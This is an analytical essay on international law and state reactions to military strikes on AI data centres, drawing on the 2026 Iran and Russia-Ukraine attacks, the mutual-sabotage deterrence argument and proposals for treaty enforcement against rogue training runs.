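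AWS divides each region into separate zones so that one can take over if another fails. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that Iran's drones crippled two of the three Emirati zones at once, along with one in Bahrain. Banking and food-delivery apps stopped working. In September AWS said it could not restore data that customers had kept only at two of the sites, although most customers had recovered from copies elsewhere (Council on Foreign Relations, *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*).

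Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed the attacks and said the sites supported "the enemy's military and intelligence activities". American and Israeli forces reportedly responded on 5 March by bombing at least two data centres in Tehran, according to *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026). Iran published a list of 29 technology sites it might hit, and on 21 July it struck the AWS site in Bahrain again, according to CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026). In October Iran's security chief threatened data centres and undersea cables if the fighting resumed.

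Governments condemned the strikes on the Emirates and Bahrain as part of Iran's wider attack on its neighbours, most formally in Security Council Resolution 2817. Most reactions specific to data centres came from businesses. Insurers raised prices or refused cover, and the Emirates reportedly began reviewing plans for Stargate UAE, a vast AI campus that Iran had threatened by name.

### The exchange between Russia and Ukraine

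Russia stepped up its attacks on Ukrainian data centres in mid-September 2026. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thought the Kremlin was looking for "alternative defeat mechanisms" after setbacks on the battlefield (The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026)). The attacks disrupted internet access for 100,000 households, and one on Kyiv killed at least three people (TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026)). Another interrupted several television channels' broadcasts. Russia's defence ministry said the centres handled intelligence data for the Ukrainian army. It then joked on social media about a mandatory "digital detox" (Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026)).

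Ukraine retaliated on 8 October with a drone attack on a data centre in Sasovo belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. President Volodymyr Zelensky told journalists that Russia had been hitting Ukraine's data centres and "we hit back". By then Russia had damaged or destroyed centres belonging to at least eight companies, according to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox’* (2026). Over the next ten days Ukraine hit two more Yandex sites, an AI hub belonging to Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank, and a centre serving the social network VKontakte. Benson notes in *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (2026) that Ukraine had not previously included data centres in its campaign against the Russian economy.

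The damage reached far beyond Yandex. Some Russians could not access their money, courts postponed hearings, and people with diabetes had trouble using blood sugar monitoring services. Taxi and food orders failed in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, and users in Armenia, Belarus and Serbia reported similar problems, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026). Most experts expected repairs to take months or years (ABC News, *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services*, 2026).

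Ukraine hit the buildings that housed Yandex's three supercomputers, which the company uses to train AI models. They run on American-designed chips that Russia will struggle to replace. One Russian internet activist thought the strikes had set the country far behind in AI. The Council on Foreign Relations expects little effect on the global AI race, because Russia was already years behind. Ukraine said it struck in retaliation, and did not claim that Yandex's models were dangerous.

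In Lenta.ru's *Атаки ВСУ на российские дата-центры назвали террористическими* (2026), Russian foreign ministry envoy Rodion Miroshnik said that the Russian data centres were civilian because they provided communications and services to ordinary residents, and that Ukraine's attacks could count as terrorism. By the same reasoning, the Ukrainian centres that carried television and household internet were civilian too, but Russia continued to hit them. Sputnik's *Russian Armed Forces Hit 5 Ukrainian Data Centers* (2026), a Russian state news report, counted strikes on five centres in October from the Russian defence ministry's announcements. The owner of one centre said a ballistic missile destroyed it beyond repair on 19 October, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026).

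There is little sign that other governments treated the data centres as a separate matter from the war, much as they paid little attention to the raids on Bushehr during the Iran-Iraq War. The exchange is therefore weak evidence of how they would respond to a peacetime strike, but better evidence of the harm such a strike would do and how quickly a victim might retaliate in kind.

### When a data centre is a lawful target

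The UN Charter governs whether a state may use force. Once a war has begun, the law of armed conflict governs what each side may hit, and it binds aggressor and victim equally. Under that law, an attacker may hit a building only if the building makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. In case of doubt, the attacker must treat the building as civilian.

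Just Security explains that Amazon's contracts with the American military do not meet this test by themselves, because an enemy force has to be using the particular site or be almost certain to use it. Iranian state television said Iran attacked to "identify the role of these centres" in supporting its enemies, but an attacker must establish that role before it strikes.

Many data centres hold both military and civilian data. A lawyer quoted by The Intercept (2026) said that, on the dominant view, military use can make the whole building a target. Lawyers disagree about how to count the harm to civilians who rely on the building. The United States and Israel would not weigh the loss of civilian servers inside such a building, whereas the International Committee of the Red Cross would require an attacker to weigh that loss and avoid it where feasible.

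Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) blames Washington for making the Gulf sites targets, because the American military used an AI model that runs on Amazon's cloud to help choose targets in Iran. But Just Security found no public evidence that the sites Iran hit were used for this. Vincent Boulanin, a researcher on military AI, told Euronews (2026) that the sites were very likely civilian and that the attack was therefore unlawful. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) says that some data centres can be military targets, but does not conclude from this that these strikes were lawful.

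These rules would make it hard to justify bombing a data centre because of an AI system it might produce. The centre's contribution to military action must be real, not speculative, and having once trained a model that the enemy now uses is not enough. Even in wartime, a centre that was training a general-purpose commercial model would qualify as a military target only if the attacker had good evidence of a military use. In peacetime, the attacker would first have to show that the strike fell within an exception to the Charter's ban on force.

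### Mutual sabotage

The best-known argument that countries will attack each other's AI projects comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. They define superintelligence as AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important field. If a rival were about to build it, they expect that a great power would fear for its survival and sabotage the project, perhaps first by cyberattack and as a last resort by bombing. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already exists and that governments should make it more stable.

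The argument is mainly about deterrence and does not depend on whether the attacks would be lawful. Bombing a data centre at that stage would be a preventive strike, not a pre-emptive one.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, though the roles could be reversed. The first is that China would expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. The second is that China would then attack American projects and delay them by at least six months. The third is that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Delaney puts these claims at about 70, 60 and 60 per cent likely, each assuming the ones before it, so the whole sequence is only about 25 per cent likely even though each step is more likely than not. These figures are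 one researcher's judgement.

Critics mainly fear that such attacks would escalate. No two nuclear-armed rivals have fought a major direct war, and bombing on American soil would invite fierce retaliation. Because AI matters to both the economy and the armed forces, the victim might also see an attack as more hostile than the attacker intended. Defenders of the theory answer that China would start with small acts of sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate. This would work only if the victim recognised a small attack as a limited warning. Israel tried to keep the al-Kibar strike small for a similar reason, but Syria was a much weaker country, and its president had his own motives for playing the attack down.

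A second criticism is that there are no clear red lines. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and a country could keep adding chips without ever taking a step large enough to provoke its rival. Some writers propose treating AI that improves itself as the limit, but Delaney considers even that vague. Supporters reply that uncertainty can also deter. For instance, NATO has not said exactly when it would shoot down a Russian aircraft, yet Russia is more careful than it would be if it expected no response.

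Uncertainty about what would provoke a strike may deter a rival, but an attacker that had never said what it forbade could hardly show other governments that its victim had crossed a line.

Delaney also observes that bombing a rival's civilian AI projects falls far outside what governments now accept, but would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. The record on nuclear sites supports this, since governments said little when Iran, Iraq and the United States bombed such sites during wars.

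### The CNAS report

Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, raised the idea of American strikes in *Superpowers and AGI*, a report published on 27 August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The report considers what would happen if China or the United States were close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human performance on a wide variety of tasks. Among other steps, it recommends that Washington run an exercise to work out when and how it might act to keep China from building AGI.

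Chinese media focused on the strikes. The Shanghai outlet Kankan News (看看新闻) reported in *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026) that Stokes wanted the Pentagon and the National Security Agency to start working out what intelligence they would need to bomb the data centres where China trained and ran AGI. It said he called these "preventive strikes" and compared the problem to how policymakers had come to understand nuclear weapons in the Cold War. A researcher at a Shanghai AI institute replied that the idea showed American anxiety.

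In *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), the news site Guancha (观察者网) relayed criticism that a US think tank's proposal to strike Chinese data centres was extremely reckless, because it treated a technology that did not yet exist as grounds for attacking civilian infrastructure. In the United States, Wilkins's *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (2026) presented the think tank's report as a call to begin preparing. The OECD's AI-written entry, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, logged the proposal as a hazard. None of these reactions came from a government.

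Some headlines went further than Stokes did. Studying whether a strike would be possible is different from recommending one, and CNAS also urged Washington to open diplomatic channels with China on AI. But a government that learned of such planning might still prepare for a strike by hiding its projects or moving them underground, much as Iraq turned to secret enrichment after it lost Osirak.

The CNAS report also contains a good argument against preventive strikes. According to the report, AGI would not automatically bring dominance, since a country would still have to turn the technology into wealth or military power, and its arrival might be gradual and unobservable. If so, an attacker could not show that it had struck at the last possible moment, or that waiting would have left it defenceless.

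### Force under a treaty

In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. He wanted governments to track AI chips and to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of these chips. He added that nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to stop such projects.

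Many readers took this as a call to start bombing. Yudkowsky answered that he was proposing a treaty that states would enforce, not attacks by individuals or a nuclear first strike. He and Nate Soares argued again for an enforced ban in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That year the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft treaty that would limit training and require monitoring of large collections of chips. As a last resort, the treaty's members could take military action against a dangerous project, whether or not the country concerned had joined.

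Yudkowsky's treaty differs from mutual sabotage in who makes the rule and whom it binds. Under mutual sabotage, as Hendrycks and his co-authors describe it, each power judges its rival and may keep building AI itself. Under the treaty, the countries that enforced the ban would also have to obey it. That partly answers Ireland's question in 1981 about why Iraq might not bomb Israel on Israel's own principle. The treaty would also give a suspected country a rule to follow and a chance to show that it is complying.

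A treaty would not make every enforcement strike lawful, however. A treaty binds only the states that join it. A member might agree in advance to let others use force on its territory, and the African Union's founding treaty already allows the Union to intervene in member states over grave crimes such as genocide. Lawyers disagree about how far such consent remains valid if the government later withdraws it. A country that never joined has given no such consent, and the UN Charter prevails over any other treaty its attackers have signed. The attackers would need the Security Council's authorisation or a valid claim of self-defence to bomb that country lawfully.

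The "rogue" data centre in Yudkowsky's essay was in a country outside the agreement, where a treaty helps least. The Council could authorise force against such a country, and a broad treaty would make it easier to win the votes. But the United States and China, which lead in AI, can each veto a resolution, so the Council could not act against either. The draft treaty avoids the veto by letting members act without the Council. That brings back much of the problem of unilateral force, because a single government could decide that the evidence was good enough.

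The critics' warning about escalation also applies to treaty enforcement. A nuclear-armed government that refused to join might retaliate regardless of what the treaty's members had agreed. Yudkowsky accepts that risk because he believes the alternative is extinction, so his argument is persuasive only to people who think extinction is likely. However, a treaty could set a clearer red line than rivals have now, such as a limit on how many chips a country may run without inspection.

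### Where the reactor comparison fails

No treaty in force obliges a government to declare its data centres or let inspectors see what the centres compute. In 1981 Iraq's supporters could point to its good record with the IAEA, and in 2025 Israel could point to the agency's finding against Iran. After a strike on a data centre, neither side would have an inspection record to cite. The victim would have broken no international rule by building the site, even in secret. There would also be no equivalent of the IAEA, whose board voted to condemn Israel after the Osirak raid.

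Governments also have no agreed sign that an AI system threatens another country. Nuclear inspectors can weigh plutonium and measure uranium enrichment, but no comparable measurement exists for AI. A data centre's appearance reveals little either, because some sites, including two of Yandex's, both train AI and provide ordinary online services.

Destroying a data centre may not remove the danger. Osirak could not make plutonium after it was destroyed, but a data centre's owner may have copies of a trained model elsewhere, as most of Amazon's customers had copies of their data. An attacker that claimed self-defence would have to explain why its strike was necessary if the project could continue at another site.

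Nobody outside Iraq depended on Osirak from day to day, and al-Kibar was not connected to an electricity grid. The Yandex strikes, by contrast, disrupted daily life in at least seven countries. Delaney suggests that people who favour mutual sabotage should want governments to put AI data centres in remote places, away from critical civilian infrastructure. That would reduce deaths, but users far away would still lose the sites' services.

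A strike may also harm foreign owners. Iraq owned Osirak, though France had an interest in it and lost a technician there. In the Emirates, Iran hit an American company's property. In an analysis published by Leeds Beckett University (2026), Hickey and colleagues consider whether investors like Amazon can recover their losses under any of the 2,660 international investment agreements. They explain that such claims are brought against the host country, for failing to protect the investment, and that national security exceptions may defeat them. The attacker would not have to pay these claims, but the owner's government could take up the complaint itself, so the attacker might face a dispute with that government as well as with the host country.

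A state's silence also counts for more in law when the state itself has been harmed. A country whose banks or hospitals stopped working after a strike on a foreign data centre would have more reason to protest than most countries had over al-Kibar. If the attacker had claimed a legal right to strike, lawyers could more easily count that country's silence as acceptance.

A government could deny a strike on a busy commercial data centre only if it had another believable explanation for the failures, such as an accidental fire. Yandex's customers noticed its outages within hours, and AWS reported the damage in the Gulf on a public web page. In 2007, by contrast, Syria told the Security Council that Israeli bombs had hit nothing, and for a month outsiders could not be sure that this was false.

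### A hidden site in an isolated country

Three explanations best fit the world's reactions to the attacks on nuclear sites: whether the victim complained, what position the United States took, and who the victim's friends were. Two hypothetical cases show what these would imply for attacks on AI data centres. In both, the countries are at peace when the attack comes.

| Condition | Hidden training site | Commercial campus |
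|---|---|---|
| Host country | Isolated, without nuclear weapons | Nuclear-armed, with many trading partners |
| Use of the site | Trains one secret AI system | Trains AI and serves customers at home and abroad |
| Owner | The government | A company with foreign investors |
| Attacker's conduct | Admits nothing | Claims the strike and pleads self-defence |
| Closest precedent | al-Kibar, 2007 | Osirak, 1981 |

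In the first case, an isolated government has built a training site in a remote area with smuggled chips, and an unknown air force destroys it. The site had no outside customers, so its loss doesn't disrupt any apps or banks. The reaction would depend mainly on whether the government complained.

The government whose data centre was struck would have some reasons to keep quiet. A complaint would expose the project, the smuggling network and the weakness of its air defences, and might prompt other governments to ask what it was building. But unlike Syria, it would not have broken a binding duty to declare the site. It could describe the site as an ordinary computing centre, and the attacker would find that hard to disprove. Inspectors found uranium particles at al-Kibar the year after the strike, but burnt servers might reveal little about the model they had been training. The government would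 therefore have more to gain from complaining than Syria had, and the attacker could rely less on it to deny what had happened.

If the victim denied the attack or played it down, most governments would probably say nothing. Commercial satellite images would soon show the ruins, but images of al-Kibar did not lead to a Security Council meeting. If the victim demanded action, the Council would probably meet, and the outcome would depend on who had attacked. The United States would veto a resolution against itself or a close ally, and China and Russia could veto resolutions against themselves. An attacker without such protection might be formally condemned, as Israel was in 1981 when the United States chose not to block the Council's criticism. But the resolution would need nine votes, which an isolated victim might not be able to find.

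The silence about al-Kibar did not create a right to bomb reactors, and tolerating a strike on an AI data centre would not create one for AI projects. But it might encourage the next attacker, who could expect silence in similar circumstances.

### A commercial campus in a nuclear-armed country

In the second case, a government announces that it has bombed a rival's largest AI campus because the company there was months away from superintelligence. It reports the strike to the Security Council as self-defence. The rival has nuclear weapons, and the campus also ran services for businesses in dozens of countries.

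The victim would certainly complain, and many governments would support it. Some would raise losses of their own. Others would object to the legal claim, because a right to bomb any company that seemed close to a breakthrough would threaten every country with an AI industry. The claim would also be weaker than Israel's in 1981. Israel could point to a weapon that Iraq might build and a war that Iraq had never ended, while this attacker would be treating a commercial product as the start of an armed attack. If the attacker was building similar systems, its rival could use the same argument to justify bombing its data centres.

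The attacker's allies might be less critical. Canada and Australia supported the 2026 attack on Iran, and other Western governments avoided judging it. But Iran had few defenders in the West and no nuclear weapons. After a strike on data centres, the attacker's allies would have to consider their trade with the victim and the chance that a nuclear war would reach them. Many would probably call for restraint first, as European governments did in June 2025, and leave the legal question for later.

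If the attacker were a permanent member of the Security Council or protected by one, a veto would block formal condemnation by the Council. The General Assembly could still condemn the strike. In March 2022, 141 countries voted there to deplore Russia's invasion of Ukraine after Russia had vetoed a Council resolution. Trading partners could also impose sanctions without a UN vote. Other countries would therefore probably not tolerate an open strike on this campus as they did the al-Kibar strike, even if the Council did nothing.

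The victim's response could harm the attacker more than any resolution. Ukraine responded to Russia's strikes on data centres within weeks, and the United States and Israel reportedly responded to Iran's within days. A nuclear-armed victim could retaliate with more force and might feel that it had to, to deter another attack. Other governments would then be reacting to a war between major powers, and their reaction might depend less on their view of the first strike than on what the victim hit in return, as happened in the Council over Iran in March 2026.
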